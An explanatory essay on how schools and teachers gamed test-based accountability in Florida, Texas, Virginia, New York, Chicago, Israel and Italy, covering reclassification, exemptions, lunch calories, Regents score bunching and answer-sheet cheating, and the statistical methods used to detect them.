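Florida introduced a new state test in 1996–97 and used the results to identify low-performing schools. Pupils with speech or language impairments counted toward a school's results, but pupils in most other disability categories, including "specific learning disability", did not. School staff have a good deal of discretion over that diagnosis, so a school could improve its results by giving it to a struggling pupil.

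*Accountability, Ability and Disability* (Figlio and Getzler, 2002) uses more than four million yearly records to follow pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large Florida counties. The share of pupils in categories exempt from the test rose from 7.3% in 1991–92 to 8.8% in the last year before the test began, and to 10.8% by 1998–99. Because the share was already rising, the later increase is weak evidence by itself that the test had an effect.

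The timing is better evidence. Pupils' scores first counted in fourth grade. Among children poor enough to qualify for free school lunches, the share who entered an exempt category between third and fourth grade rose from 3.3% before the test was introduced to 3.8% afterward. Among better-off children it stayed at 1.9%. Neither group showed a significant change between any other elementary grades. A general trend toward diagnosing more disabilities would not explain an increase only among poor children and only in the year before their scores began to count.

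Figlio and Getzler also used a statistical model to compare each child with the same child in other years. Without adjusting for the existing trend, they estimated that the test raised a pupil's chance of being in an exempt category by 5.6 percentage points, against an average rate of 8.9%. After adjusting for the trend, they estimated an effect of about 1 point for better-off children and about 5 points for poor ones. The estimate for poor children looks high, because their actual rate rose by only 2.6 points between the last year before the test and the end of the study. The evidence that schools reclassified pupils is stronger than the evidence on how many they reclassified.

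In two counties, the researchers could also see pupils' earlier scores on another test. Among pupils already in a disability category, low scorers became more likely to move from a category that counted toward the school's rating to one that didn't. The test may have alerted teachers to disabilities they had missed, but that would not easily explain this shift, since these pupils were already classified as disabled. Schools with many poor pupils, which had the most to fear from the ratings, reclassified low scorers most often.

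Some of these children may have benefited from help they should already have had. But special education cost about 1.9 times as much per pupil as ordinary schooling, and many states limit how many pupils each special-education teacher can take. Unnecessary placements can therefore keep out children who need special education.

Texas schools could also exempt some pupils from testing. The state's ratings changed at fixed pass rates, so a school just short of a better rating had more to gain from exempting weak pupils than a school far from one. The economists Julie Cullen and Randall Reback used this difference to test whether schools were choosing exemptions to suit their ratings, and found that they were, to what they judged to be a moderate extent. In Chicago, Brian Jacob found that low-achieving pupils in struggling schools were the most likely to enter special education after the district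 introduced its own accountability program. These studies used different methods in different places, so a flaw in any one of them is less likely to have produced the result.

A school can also keep a pupil away on test day. David Figlio, who worked on the Florida disability study, later examined whether schools used suspensions to do this. His data covered 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools over four years (Education Week, 2006). The school suspended two pupils in each incident, so Figlio could compare punishments for the same event. In 60% of cases, one pupil got a longer suspension than the other. Low-achieving pupils received 2.35 days on average, and higher-achieving pupils 1.91.

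This gap grew substantially around the time of the tests, and only in the grades where the tests had high stakes. The gap might exist because low achievers had worse disciplinary records or played a larger part in the trouble, but it is hard to see why their share of the blame would increase only at that time of year and in those grades.

A spokeswoman for Florida's education department replied that keeping low achievers from the test would no longer help a school, because a 2002 change had tied rewards to improvement. That should protect a weak pupil who is catching up, but a school would still gain if a pupil who was falling further behind missed the test.

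Schools in Chile have used the same tactic. *Missing children*, a study of an accountability program there, found that many schools, especially those serving disadvantaged children, kept low-performing pupils from taking the tests. Average fourth-grade reading and mathematics scores rose by 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations over six years, and the study attributes half of that rise to the program.

### Extra calories on test day

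Virginia threatened schools with sanctions if fewer than 70% of their pupils reached a minimum standard. *Food for Thought* (Figlio and Winicki, 2002) examined whether schools responded by changing their lunch menus. This could raise scores because experiments had found that glucose briefly improves mental performance, and free and cheap lunches reach the poorer pupils, who are the most likely to be below the pass mark. The state education officials in charge of the tests and ratings would probably not notice a change, because the federal agriculture department checks the menus.

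The study used daily menus from a random sample of 23 school districts in the spring of 2000. Seven had at least one school in danger of sanctions.

| Average calories per lunch | Week before | Test days | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with a school in danger | 761 | 863 | 745 |
| Other districts | 835 | 793 | 834 |

Figlio and Winicki made a difference-in-differences comparison. On test days, lunches in districts with a school in danger had 110 more calories than in the surrounding weeks, while lunches in other districts had about 42 fewer, a difference of about 152. After adjusting for lasting differences between districts, they estimate the difference at 140 calories. About a third of the difference comes from the fall in the other districts, which the theory of gaming doesn't predict.

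The researchers repeated the calculation for six other weeks in February and March, as if the tests had taken place then. None showed a significant increase in calories, and the largest estimate was about 60. The result also did not depend on any single district. Schools served pizza, cheeseburgers or tacos on 35% of test days and 34% of other days, which suggests that the cooks were not just treating nervous children to their favorite food. Nutrition did not improve generally, since vitamin C fell slightly relative to the other districts.

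The evidence that the calories raised scores is much weaker. Within the seven districts, 100 extra calories went with a mathematics pass rate about 11 points higher, after allowing for the previous year's results. The estimates for English and for history and social studies were about 6 points, and neither was statistically significant at the usual level. Eleven points is a large effect for 100 calories, especially as lunch can help only with a test taken after it. With so few districts, some other difference between them could easily account for it. Figlio and Winicki did not measure learning, but any boost from sugar would wear off within hours, so whatever it added to the scores would be inflation.

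### Texas pupils as adults

If a school's response to pressure teaches pupils something useful, they should still benefit years after the test. David Deming, Sarah Cohodes, Jennifer Jennings and Christopher Jencks looked for such benefits by linking the records of pupils at Texas high schools in the 1990s to data on college and earnings. Texas kept raising the pass rate that a school needed to avoid the lowest rating, so a school could be safe with one year's pupils and at risk of that rating with the next year's. This let the researchers compare pupils from the same school when it was under different amounts of pressure.

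Pressure on schools that risked the lowest rating helped their pupils. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* reports that these pupils were more likely to attend and graduate from a four-year college and earned more at age 25. Coaching that helped only with the state test would probably not have these effects.

Better schools trying to win a higher rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting low-scoring pupils, so that their results didn't count. Those pupils were later less likely to have completed college, and they earned less. Neglecting a pupil whose score doesn't count does not lower a school's rating.

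Both groups of schools had the same exemption rules but were close to different ratings. Simple arithmetic suggests why that mattered. Texas based its ratings largely on pass rates. Suppose two schools have 100 pupils each, and each is three points short of the pass rate it needs.

| Pass rate now | Pass rate needed | Extra pupils who must pass | Failing pupils to exempt instead |
|---|---|---|---|
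| 27% | 30% | 3 | 10 |
| 77% | 80% | 3 | 4 |

The weaker school would have to exempt ten pupils to match the effect of teaching three more to pass. It can choose those three from 73 failing pupils, some of whom are probably close to the pass mark. The stronger school needs only four exemptions, and many of its only 23 failing pupils may be a long way from passing. Teaching is therefore the easier way to escape a low rating, but exemption may be easier for a school trying to reach a high one.

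If this explanation is right, the harm came from allowing exemptions in a system that also rewarded high pass rates. Without exemptions, the stronger school would have had to teach three more pupils well enough to pass. The arithmetic does not prove this happened, because schools near the top differed from those near the bottom in many other ways.

The rules in the United States have changed since then, so the old estimates from Florida and Texas are a poor guide to how much exclusion happens today. No Child Left Behind made schools count pupils with disabilities and required those pupils to meet the standard as a group. Figlio and Getzler predicted that schools would find ways around this too, perhaps by classifying weak pupils as disabled to get them extra time on the test, or by adding able pupils with mild dyslexia to the disabled group to raise its pass rate.

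The law also required schools to test at least 95% of their pupils. Under its successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, absent pupils beyond the permitted 5% count as not having reached the standard. That limit would stop the weaker school in the example from leaving out ten pupils, but the stronger school needs to leave out only four, which the limit allows.

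## How were New York's Regents scores altered, and how was it found out?

For years, New York's high schools graded their own pupils' state exams, so teachers could raise the marks. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) estimate in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that between 2004 and 2010 teachers in New York City altered about 6% of scores on the main Regents exams to lift pupils over a pass mark. The practice ended when teachers from other schools took over the grading.

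### Exams that schools graded themselves

New York has held Regents exams since 1878. In the years of the study, pupils had to pass five of them to graduate from high school: English, mathematics, science, American history and global history. They usually took each exam at the end of the course it covered.

Scores run from 0 to 100, and the most important cutoffs were 65 and 55. A pupil who scored at least 65 on all five exams could get a Regents diploma. Pupils who had entered high school before the fall of 2005 could also graduate with a less prestigious "local" diploma by scoring at least 55 on all five. The state then raised this lower standard in steps, and for pupils entering from the fall of 2008 it kept the local diploma only for those with disabilities. An Advanced Regents diploma required at least 65 on additional exams in mathematics, science and a foreign language.

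Schools were also judged on Regents results, which counted toward their federal ratings under No Child Left Behind. New York City later began giving each high school a grade from A to F that depended heavily on its pass rates.

The graders were teachers at the pupil's own school, though not necessarily the pupil's own teacher. They had to use judgment to mark essays and other open questions, but not multiple-choice answers. They added up the points and used a conversion chart to turn the total into a score out of 100, so they could see exactly how far a paper was from passing. Pupils never saw the chart and could not have aimed for exactly 65, so their efforts cannot explain why so many of them got that score.

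State rules also drew teachers' attention to near misses. Schools had to grade mathematics and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64, with different teachers rating the open questions. Principals could order the same for papers between 50 and 54. The rule was meant to make grading more accurate, but it did not cover papers that had just passed. Even honest graders would therefore have raised the pass rate slightly, because they would have corrected mistakes that had failed pupils but not those that had passed them.

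A single essay point could decide whether a pupil passed. On the June 2009 English exam, a pupil with 17 correct multiple-choice answers and 15 essay points scored 63, below the higher cutoff. With 16 essay points, the same pupil scored 67. Teachers rated each essay from one to four, and whether an essay deserves a three or a four is often debatable. A teacher who knew that a paper was just short of the cutoff could usually award the extra point without appearing to commit fraud.

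### Counting the missing scores

The city's records gave Dee and colleagues each pupil's final score, but not the altered papers, the marks for separate questions or the graders' names. So they looked for *bunching*, which means too many scores at or just above a cutoff and too few just below it. Among hundreds of thousands of pupils, knowledge should vary smoothly. If about 2% score 62 and about 2% score 68, about 2% should also score 65.

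The method starts by counting the papers at each score. Some spikes in these counts have an innocent cause. On the June 2004 biology exam, 1,820 papers scored 77, about twice as many as scored 76 or 78, because two point totals converted to 77. In such cases, the researchers divided the count by the number of point totals that converted to that score.

The researchers then defined the range in which a teacher might have changed a score. It began at 50 for the lower cutoff and 60 for the higher one, following the re-scoring rules. It ended at the highest score that a failing paper could reach with one more point on an open question. In mathematics and science, that was normally the cutoff itself, because teachers could add points one at a time. In English and history, it was usually 67 or 68 for the higher cutoff, because an essay point was worth about four points on the final scale. Basing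 the range on the grading rules strengthens the study, because researchers who choose a range after looking at the counts can make a bump seem larger than it is.

The next step was to fit a smooth curve to the counts outside that range:

expected share of papers at score s = π₀ + π₁s + π₂s² + … + π₆s⁶

The seven π's are chosen, separately for each exam and date, to bring the curve as close as possible to the actual counts outside the range. The curve's height inside the range estimates how many papers would have received each score if nobody had altered any.

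An invented example shows the rest of the calculation. Suppose the curve predicts 100 papers at every score from 60 to 65.

| Score | Papers expected | Papers found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 61 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 62 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 63 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 64 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 65 | 100 | 300 | +200 |

There are 200 fewer papers than expected below the cutoff and 200 more than expected at the cutoff. The estimate of altered papers is the average of the two, (200 + 200)/2 = 200. Dividing by the 600 papers expected in the range gives an in-range rate of one-third. This rate slightly understates how lenient these teachers were, because 100 of the 600 papers would have scored 65 anyway. The teachers passed 200 of the 500 pupils who should have failed, or 40%.

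With real exams, the number of extra papers above the cutoff and the number missing from below it differ a little by chance, and averaging the two makes the estimate more precise. On the Regents exams the two numbers were nearly equal, as we would expect if the extra papers were the missing ones.

The method detects only changes aimed at a cutoff. A teacher who added three points to every paper would shift the whole distribution to the right without creating a bump, so the estimates leave out this kind of inflation. The method also can't identify which of the 300 pupils with 65 in the example are the 200 who passed because a teacher raised their scores.

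### The extent of the practice

Dee and colleagues applied the method to 1.63 million core exams that about 515,000 pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They used only each pupil's first attempt at a subject, because pupils who keep retaking an exam until they pass would produce some bunching even if no scores were altered. They estimate that teachers altered 5.7% of these exams, or roughly 93,000. Among exams with scores in the range around a cutoff, the estimated rate was 44%.

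Scores bunched in every core subject, though somewhat less in mathematics and science, where multiple-choice questions carried more of the marks. Changing a pupil's multiple-choice answer is harder to pass off as a judgment about quality, but some teachers apparently did it. The June 2001 chemistry exam was entirely multiple-choice, and its scores still bunched at 55 and 65, though less than on similar exams. Scores also bunched slightly at 75 and 85, which some public colleges in the state used as entry requirements or for course credit. An early version of the research, which covered the whole state, found that schools altered 3 to 5% of exams, so the practice was not limited to New York City.

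The share of just-failing scores that were raised to a pass varied widely among schools, from 24% at the 10th percentile to 56% at the 90th. No significant group of schools had a share near zero. Schools' size, poverty and ethnic mix explain almost none of the variation.

Black and Hispanic pupils had a larger share of their exams altered than white and Asian pupils (6.6% against 3.6%), but only because more of them scored near a cutoff. Among pupils who did score near a cutoff, white and Asian pupils were slightly more likely to get the extra points (47% against 43%).

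Teachers also gave the extra points more often to well-behaved pupils than to those with disciplinary records or many absences. To check whether this was because well-behaved pupils tended to go to more lenient schools, the researchers randomly shuffled the behavior records among pupils who took the same exam at the same school, then re-estimated the rates. If differences between schools had caused the gap, it would have remained, but it disappeared. Teachers seem to have used what they knew about individual pupils, though the state's marking instructions gave them no reason to consider it. The ethnic gap shrank by more than half in the same test, so differences between schools account for only part of it. Other traits associated with ethnicity may explain some of the rest.

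### Could teachers have been correcting mistakes?

Schools had to regrade many of these exams, so the score changes could have an innocent explanation. Grading is imprecise, and a second reading should catch some errors.

But honest corrections would lower some scores as well as raise others. If there were 100 papers at each score from 60 to 64, and a second reading found half at each score three points too low and the other half three points too high, 150 of the 500 papers would rise to 65 or above and 150 would fall below 60. That would leave extra papers just below the range as well as just above it. On the real exams, the distribution just below 50 was smooth, with no sign of papers that had come down from the 50–54 range.

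The position of the extra scores also points to deliberate alteration. In mathematics and science, where teachers could add points one at a time, nearly all the extra papers scored exactly 55 or 65, while the missing ones came fairly evenly from the five scores below each. A teacher correcting real errors would sometimes have raised a 63 to 66 or 67.

On the English exam, teachers seem to have left many papers at 60 alone because one extra essay point would not have been enough to pass them. An extra point raises a 64 to 68, but it raises a 60 only to 64, which still fails. Slightly more papers were missing at 64 than at 61, 62 or 63. If teachers had been correcting errors wherever they found them, fewer would have been missing at 64, because papers raised from 60 would have partly refilled the gap.

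The way New York builds its tests probably doesn't explain the bumps in Regents scores at the pass marks. The city's pupils in grades three to eight also took high-stakes tests with strict cutoffs, but the state graded those centrally, and the scores ran smoothly through the cutoffs.

Even if the teachers were correcting errors, they must have corrected only the ones that hurt pupils and stopped as soon as the pupil passed, which Dee and colleagues still consider manipulation. A teacher might believe that a pupil with 63 deserved to pass, and might sometimes be right, but a score changed for that reason no longer measures how the pupil did on the exam.

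### Why teachers did it

The obvious suspect is pressure on schools. Dee and colleagues compared in-range rates where the pressure was stronger and where it was weaker.

| Comparison | More pressure | Less pressure |
|---|---|---|
| After and before federal and city accountability | 42% | 60% |
| Schools that missed or met the federal target the year before | 44.1% | 43.8% |
| Schools with a city grade of D or F, or of A or B | 43.4% | 42.1% |
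| Schools with and without bonuses for staff | 41.3% | 44.2% |

None of the rates in the middle column is clearly higher, as we would expect if schools had altered scores mainly to protect their ratings. Altering scores was already common in 2001, before either accountability system existed, so neither can have started it.

The rates combine both cutoffs, and the 55 cutoff mattered less as the state phased out the local diploma. Over these years, bunching at 55 faded while bunching at 65 grew. The change at 55 may explain part of the drop from 60% to 42%, so the drop doesn't show that accountability made teachers more honest.

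The comparison of schools with and without bonuses comes from a randomized experiment, so other differences between the schools are less likely to distort it. From 2007–08 to 2009–10, the city offered some schools up to $3,000 for each unionized staff member if the school met a target that depended partly on Regents pass rates. Alteration was, if anything, a little rarer in those schools. But the economist Roland Fryer, who evaluated the experiment, found that the bonuses had no effect on teachers' absences or on pupils' attendance, behavior or achievement. Because the bonuses changed none of these, the experiment is a weak test of whether teachers would alter scores for money. In Chicago, how often teachers cheated did depend strongly on incentives.

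Wanting to get pupils through high school doesn't fully explain why teachers altered scores, because they also did so for pupils who were in no danger of leaving without a diploma. These pupils chose to take exams in chemistry, physics and advanced mathematics to earn a better diploma. The in-range rate at the 65 cutoff on these exams was 37%, not far below the rate on the required ones.

Particular groups of teachers seem to have altered the scores on their own. If a principal had been behind it, a school that altered many English papers should have altered many mathematics papers too, but the correlations between subjects within a school were mostly low, from less than 0.1 to 0.3. The two history exams were the exception, with a correlation of 0.78, and the same social studies teachers probably graded both.

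The researchers also followed each subject in each school from 2004–06 to 2007–09 and checked how many of its teachers had stayed. Suppose one English department's in-range rate was ten percentage points higher than another's in the first period. The researchers estimated that the gap would shrink to less than one point by the second period if both departments had replaced all their teachers, but only to about nine points if both had kept everyone. High turnover may accompany other changes in a school, such as a new principal, so the researchers also compared subjects within the same school, which share a principal, and found much the same result.

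Dee and colleagues conclude that sparing pupils the consequences of barely failing had become a "cultural norm" in New York's high schools, and that altruism was an important motive. Teachers' shift from helping pupils reach 55 to helping them reach 65 supports this, since they followed the mark that counted for the pupil. So does their favoring of well-behaved pupils, with whom they presumably sympathized more.

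The researchers reached this conclusion largely by eliminating other explanations, and they accept that a more specific cause may turn up. They did not know who graded each paper, so they could not check whether the lenient graders were, for example, older, newer to the school or closer to the pupils. Teachers can also have selfish reasons for leniency that no accountability system records, such as not wanting to teach a pupil again or face an angry parent. These reasons would produce the same bunching at 65, and a department could pass them on to new colleagues just as it could pass on kindness.

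Whether the motive was kind or selfish, an employer or college that took a 65 as proof of a minimum standard was wrong about many of the pupils who scored exactly 65. The extra points helped some pupils graduate but seem to have kept others from going on to harder courses.

### How it ended

On February 2, 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* reported the pattern, using statewide data that its reporters had obtained through a freedom-of-information request and shared with the researchers. According to *Test-score inflation can boost graduation rates but comes with consequences* (Andrews, 2016), the report was based on the researchers' analysis. Two weeks later, the *New York Times* published its own analysis, in which a state education department official acknowledged that the anomalies were not a new discovery.

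The department could have detected the manipulation. It received every school's results and wrote the grading rules, and a graph of the number of pupils at each score clearly shows the bunching in scores from 2001. Goodhart's warning about officials who ignore manipulation by the people they regulate seems to fit, although nobody has shown why the department did not act sooner.

In May 2011, soon after the story became public, New York's Board of Regents, which oversees education in the state, ordered schools to stop re-scoring papers that fell just short. The instructions for that June's exams, in every subject, required schools to rate each open question only once, whatever the final score. In October the board decided that from January 2013 teachers could no longer grade their own pupils' state exams.

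New York City tried the second change early. For the June 2012 exams, 164 of the 330 high schools in the study sent core papers to central sites, where teachers from other schools graded them. The rest still graded their own. By June 2013, every high school in the city used central grading.

| In-range rate at the 65 cutoff | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| June 2010: own grading, re-scoring allowed | 73% | 62% |
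| June 2011: own grading, no re-scoring | 17% | 13% |
| June 2012: central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| June 2013: central grading everywhere | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The 2010 rates are higher than the 44% average for the whole period because they cover only the 65 cutoff, which by then was the one that mattered for nearly all pupils.

Score manipulation fell by about four-fifths within months of the order to stop re-scoring. The effect of the order can't be separated from that of the publicity, because teachers who graded papers in June 2011 had also had four months to learn that reporters and officials could see the bump in the scores. A year later, teachers in schools that still did their own grading were still altering about one in eight of the papers in the range.

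The pilot isolates the effect of central grading better, since the publicity and the ban applied to both groups of schools. Between 2011 and 2012 the rate fell by 16.8 points in the pilot schools and by 0.7 in the others. The difference-in-differences estimate of central grading's effect is therefore about 16 points, which was practically all the alteration that remained. Schools joined the pilot mostly through networks that shared administrative work, rather than being chosen at random, but their pupils' earlier test scores were similar to those elsewhere. The pilot cannot show whether central grading would have been enough by itself, because no school combined it with the old re-scoring rules.

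The result also settles most of the remaining argument over whether the score changes were honest corrections. If the bumps had come from the design of the exams or from ordinary grading mistakes, they would not have vanished when strangers graded the papers.

### What depends on the exams now

Education Next's *Revising Graduation Requirements Could Improve Academic Rigor in New York* notes that the state cut the number of Regents exams pupils must pass to graduate from five to four. In September 2026 the Board of Regents went further and told officials to end the requirement. Pupils who graduate in 2027 must still pass the exams, but those who graduate in January 2028 or later will not need to, according to *Regents exams set to become optional for 2028 graduates* (2026). The change still needs a final vote, which the board will take in June 2027 after officials present the regulations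 in February, according to the Post-Journal's *New Role For Regents* (2026). New York also plans to replace its several diplomas with a single one, and pupils with good Regents results would have a seal or endorsement added to it.

Most pupils will still have to take the Regents exams, or approved alternatives, in four subjects, because federal law requires the state to test high-school pupils. New York hopes to introduce a new assessment system in spring 2030, as Heyward (2026) reports in *NY students will still have to take Regents exams*.

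If teachers raised scores to protect their pupils, this change removes most of their reason to do so on the Regents exams. They may instead be lenient in grading whatever replaces the exams in deciding graduation. The state is considering rules that would let schools judge pupils by projects, internships, research papers and presentations, which a pupil's own teachers would presumably grade. Dee and colleagues already suspected that teachers inflate ordinary course grades to some degree to save pupils from failing. Such leniency would be much harder to detect than the bump at 65, because the bunching method needs many pupils taking the same exam, scored on a fine scale with a fixed pass mark, and school projects meet none of these conditions.

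## Do teachers cheat more when more depends on the scores?

Pressure on schools did not seem to make teachers alter more scores in New York, but it did in Chicago. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Jacob and Levitt studied the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice test that Chicago's elementary pupils took each May. They had every answer given by pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000.

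They did not have the answer sheets, so they could not look for erasures. They also could not tell whether a teacher had changed answers after the test, given pupils answers during it or taught from a stolen copy. They count all three as cheating, whether by a teacher or an administrator.

### Two signs of cheating

One sign is a jump in a class's scores that vanishes the next year. Pupils keep much of what a good teacher has taught them, but a false score leaves them with nothing to keep. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes in the same grade, subject and year, from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest). They then combined it with the same pupils' rank the following year:

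SCORE = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks 0.95 this year and 0.10 next year gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71. If its pupils rank 0.50 next year, as they might after a year with an excellent teacher, it gets 0.90 + 0.25 = 1.15.

The other sign of cheating is a pattern in the answers, because the quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same few questions on many answer sheets. This invented grid shows an example, with the questions getting harder from left to right.

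| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | B | D | A | C | A | D | B | C |
| Pupil 1 | B | A | A | D | **A** | **D** | **B** | B |
| Pupil 2 | C | D | B | C | **A** | **D** | **B** | A |
| Pupil 3 | B | B | A | A | **A** | **D** | **B** | D |
| Pupil 4 | A | D | C | B | **A** | **D** | **B** | C |

The four pupils got only 7 of 16 answers right on the four easiest questions, yet all of them got questions 5 to 7 right. If each pupil worked alone and had a 40% chance of getting each of those three questions right, the chance that all 12 answers would be correct is 0.4¹², or about one in 60,000.

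Jacob and Levitt estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, then searched each class for the least likely block of identical answers. They also used three measures that can detect subtler cheating: how similar the pupils' answers were across the whole test, whether the similarity was concentrated in a few questions, and whether pupils got hard questions right while missing easy ones.

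### How common cheating was in Chicago

Honest classes sometimes show suspicious answers or a large score swing by chance, but they should rarely show both. Among classes with ordinary answers, the two signs were almost unrelated. Among those with the most suspicious answers, large swings suddenly became much more common, and Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating. Suppose that 5% of ordinary classes have a large swing. Of 1,000 classes with very suspicious answers, about 50 should then have one by chance. If 250 do, about 200 of them probably cheated.

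The researchers estimated that between 1.1% and 2.1% of classes cheated on any one test, depending on where they drew the line for "suspicious". Pupils took four tests, one in reading and three in mathematics, and an estimated 3.4% to 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one. They summarize this as at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms a year.

The estimate assumes that in honest classes the two signs of cheating would be as weakly related at the extreme as they are in the middle. To test this, the researchers shuffled pupils into imaginary classes and ran the same calculation, which found no cheating. Shuffling also removes anything else classmates share, such as a teacher who spent months on fractions, so this test can't rule out the effects of shared teaching. But in the suspected classes, the questions with the most similar answers were no more likely than usual to test the same skill,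 so teaching particular topics doesn't seem to explain the similarity.

The true rate is probably higher, because the method misses many cases. When the researchers altered real answer sheets to imitate crude cheating, changing three answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected only 4% of cases. With six answers changed for half the class, it detected fewer than 60%, or 34% if the changes were scattered. If a good teacher had raised scores by the same six questions, the method wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time. The method also can't detect a teacher who allows extra time. The researchers also chose not to count a practice that looked common, in which nearly every pupil in a class ended the test with a long run of the same letter. The test had no penalty for guessing, so somebody had probably filled in the blanks or told the pupils to do it.

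### Probation and the end of social promotion

Until 1996, Chicago used the test mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. The district then began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. A school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. The district also ended *social promotion*, the practice of moving pupils up a grade regardless of what they had learned. From 1997, third- and sixth-graders had to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics to move up.

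If higher stakes cause cheating, cheating should have increased most in weak classes, whose schools and pupils were most at risk. For a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a test by about 0.65 percentage points, and the end of social promotion raised it by about 0.43. (The paper's text gives these figures the other way round, but its regression results imply this order.) Both increases are large compared with the average rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

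The result held when Jacob and Levitt compared classes within the same school and year. Other reforms may have reached weak schools at the same time, but they would mostly have affected every class in a school, so they probably don't explain the result. Teachers responded even though the threats were fairly mild. The district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years, and ending social promotion did not directly affect teachers' pay.

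Several details fit the idea that teachers weighed the gains from cheating against its difficulty. They were less likely to alter the answers of pupils whose scores did not count in the official results. They cheated most for pupils who had scored between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, many of whom needed only a little help to reach the norm that decided probation. Teachers of classes that mixed two grades were 65% less likely to cheat, probably because they would have needed two sets of correct answers.

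However, there was cheating in Chicago before the stakes rose in 1996. A study there in the mid-1980s found that schools with suspicious results did much worse on a second test given under closer supervision.

### The supervised retest

In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for the district's annual retests. The district could afford about 120 retests (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). The next year's scores didn't exist yet, so the economists relied on the current year's gains and answer patterns. For comparison, they also included classes with large gains but normal answer patterns, whose teachers were probably just good, and classes chosen at random.

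Three to four weeks after the official test, trained staff from the district gave 117 classes a different version of it and kept the answer sheets under guard. The table shows how much each group's scores had risen on the official test since the previous year, and how they then changed on the retest. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

| Group | Classes | Reading gain | Reading retest | Math gain | Math retest |
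|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain, suspicious answers | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | 30.0 | −10.7 |
| Suspicious answers only | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | 17.3 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | – | – |
| Large gain, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | 28.8 | −3.3 |
| Random (subjects combined) | 24 | 14.5 | −2.3 | – | – |

In reading, the most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress within a month. Pupils knew the retest didn't count, so they may have tried less hard, but that should have lowered scores in every group. Luck is another possible explanation, since classes picked for very large gains tend to fall back. The mathematics results are a better test of this, because the suspected cheats' classes and the good teachers' classes had made almost equal gains before the retest. The suspected classes then fell by 10.7 points and the good teachers' classes by 3.3.

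Students in classes with suspicious answers but no large gain had learned very little. Without the false points, their reading scores had risen by only 7.8 points in a year, about half the normal amount. Jacob and Levitt suspect that the teachers of these classes cheated to hide poor teaching.

The retest also showed which signs of cheating best predicted a drop in scores. Classes with the most extreme pattern of right answers on hard questions and wrong answers on easy ones lost about 10 points more than others. The most extreme blocks of identical answers predicted a drop of only three or four points, even though they look like strong evidence of cheating.

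The district investigated the 29 classes with the largest falls, checking for erasures and visiting schools, and later began disciplinary action against a number of teachers, principals and other staff. The researchers knew of only one case in the previous ten years in which the district had punished anyone for cheating on this test. Individual teachers seemed to have done most of the cheating, but in at least two schools the evidence pointed to administrators.

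### Bonuses without cheating in Israel

Mild threats led to cheating in Chicago, and large cash prizes might too. *Performance Pay and Teachers' Effort, Productivity, and Grading Ethics* (Lavy, 2009) studied a program that offered such prizes at 48 Israeli high schools with weak results. Teachers competed on how far their pupils' pass rates and average scores in the graduation exams exceeded what the pupils' backgrounds would predict. Prizes ranged from $1,750 to $7,500 per class, when a high-school teacher earned about $30,000 a year.

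Half of a pupil's final mark came from a national exam, which two outside examiners graded without knowing the pupil's name or school. The other half came from a similar exam that the pupil's own teacher graded. A teacher who added ten points to every school exam would have raised her class's final marks by five. The education ministry compared the two sets of marks, and teachers whose school marks were far too high could lose their bonus. But the ministry treated a class as an outlier only if its average was at least 20 points higher on the school exam than on the national exam, so teachers could grade quite generously without being flagged.

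Teachers in the bonus schools don't seem to have inflated their marks. In the largest sample, they marked slightly more strictly, relative to the national exam, than teachers in comparison schools. The difference in mathematics was 0.073 standard deviations the year before the program and 0.072 during it, while in English it rose from 0.118 to 0.137. In the smaller sample that Lavy relies on most, marking became more lenient relative to the comparison schools, by 0.135 in mathematics and 0.239 in English, but these estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no change. The study therefore provides stronger evidence against widespread inflation than against a small amount.

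Pupils' results also improved on the exams that outsiders graded, and the bonus teachers reported working more hours after school. But teachers had little time to work out how to game the program, because they learned of it in the middle of the school year and the government ended it after that year instead of the planned three.

### Manipulation without stakes in Italy

*In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2017) studied tests from which Italian teachers had almost nothing to gain. It used second- and fifth-graders' results in mathematics and Italian from 2009–10 to 2011–12. Nobody, including the pupils, received individual scores, and the results did not affect teachers' pay or jobs. Yet about 5% of classes had scores that had probably been manipulated, roughly the rate in Chicago. In second-grade mathematics, the rate was 14% in the south but only 2% in the north and center.

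Teachers supervised and graded the tests themselves. They then had to copy every pupil's answers by hand onto machine-readable sheets, usually after school and without extra pay. The researchers argue that many southern teachers avoided this chore by inventing the answers. They compare this to "curbstoning", in which survey interviewers make up responses instead of doing the interviews.

The pattern of answers supports them. A teacher who wanted to make her class look good without attracting attention would correct only some of the answers to hard questions. But in the classes with manipulated scores, the answers were close to perfect on every question. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers identified manipulation partly by unusually high and uniform scores, so their method could easily miss a teacher who had changed only a few answers.

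In the south, having ten more pupils in a class reduced manipulation in mathematics by about five percentage points, even though a larger class means more answers for the teacher to copy out, which should tempt a lazy teacher more. Teachers probably shared the work in large classes, and few people would invent answers in front of a colleague. After allowing for manipulation, the researchers found that class size had no effect on learning, although southern pupils had seemed to do better in small classes.

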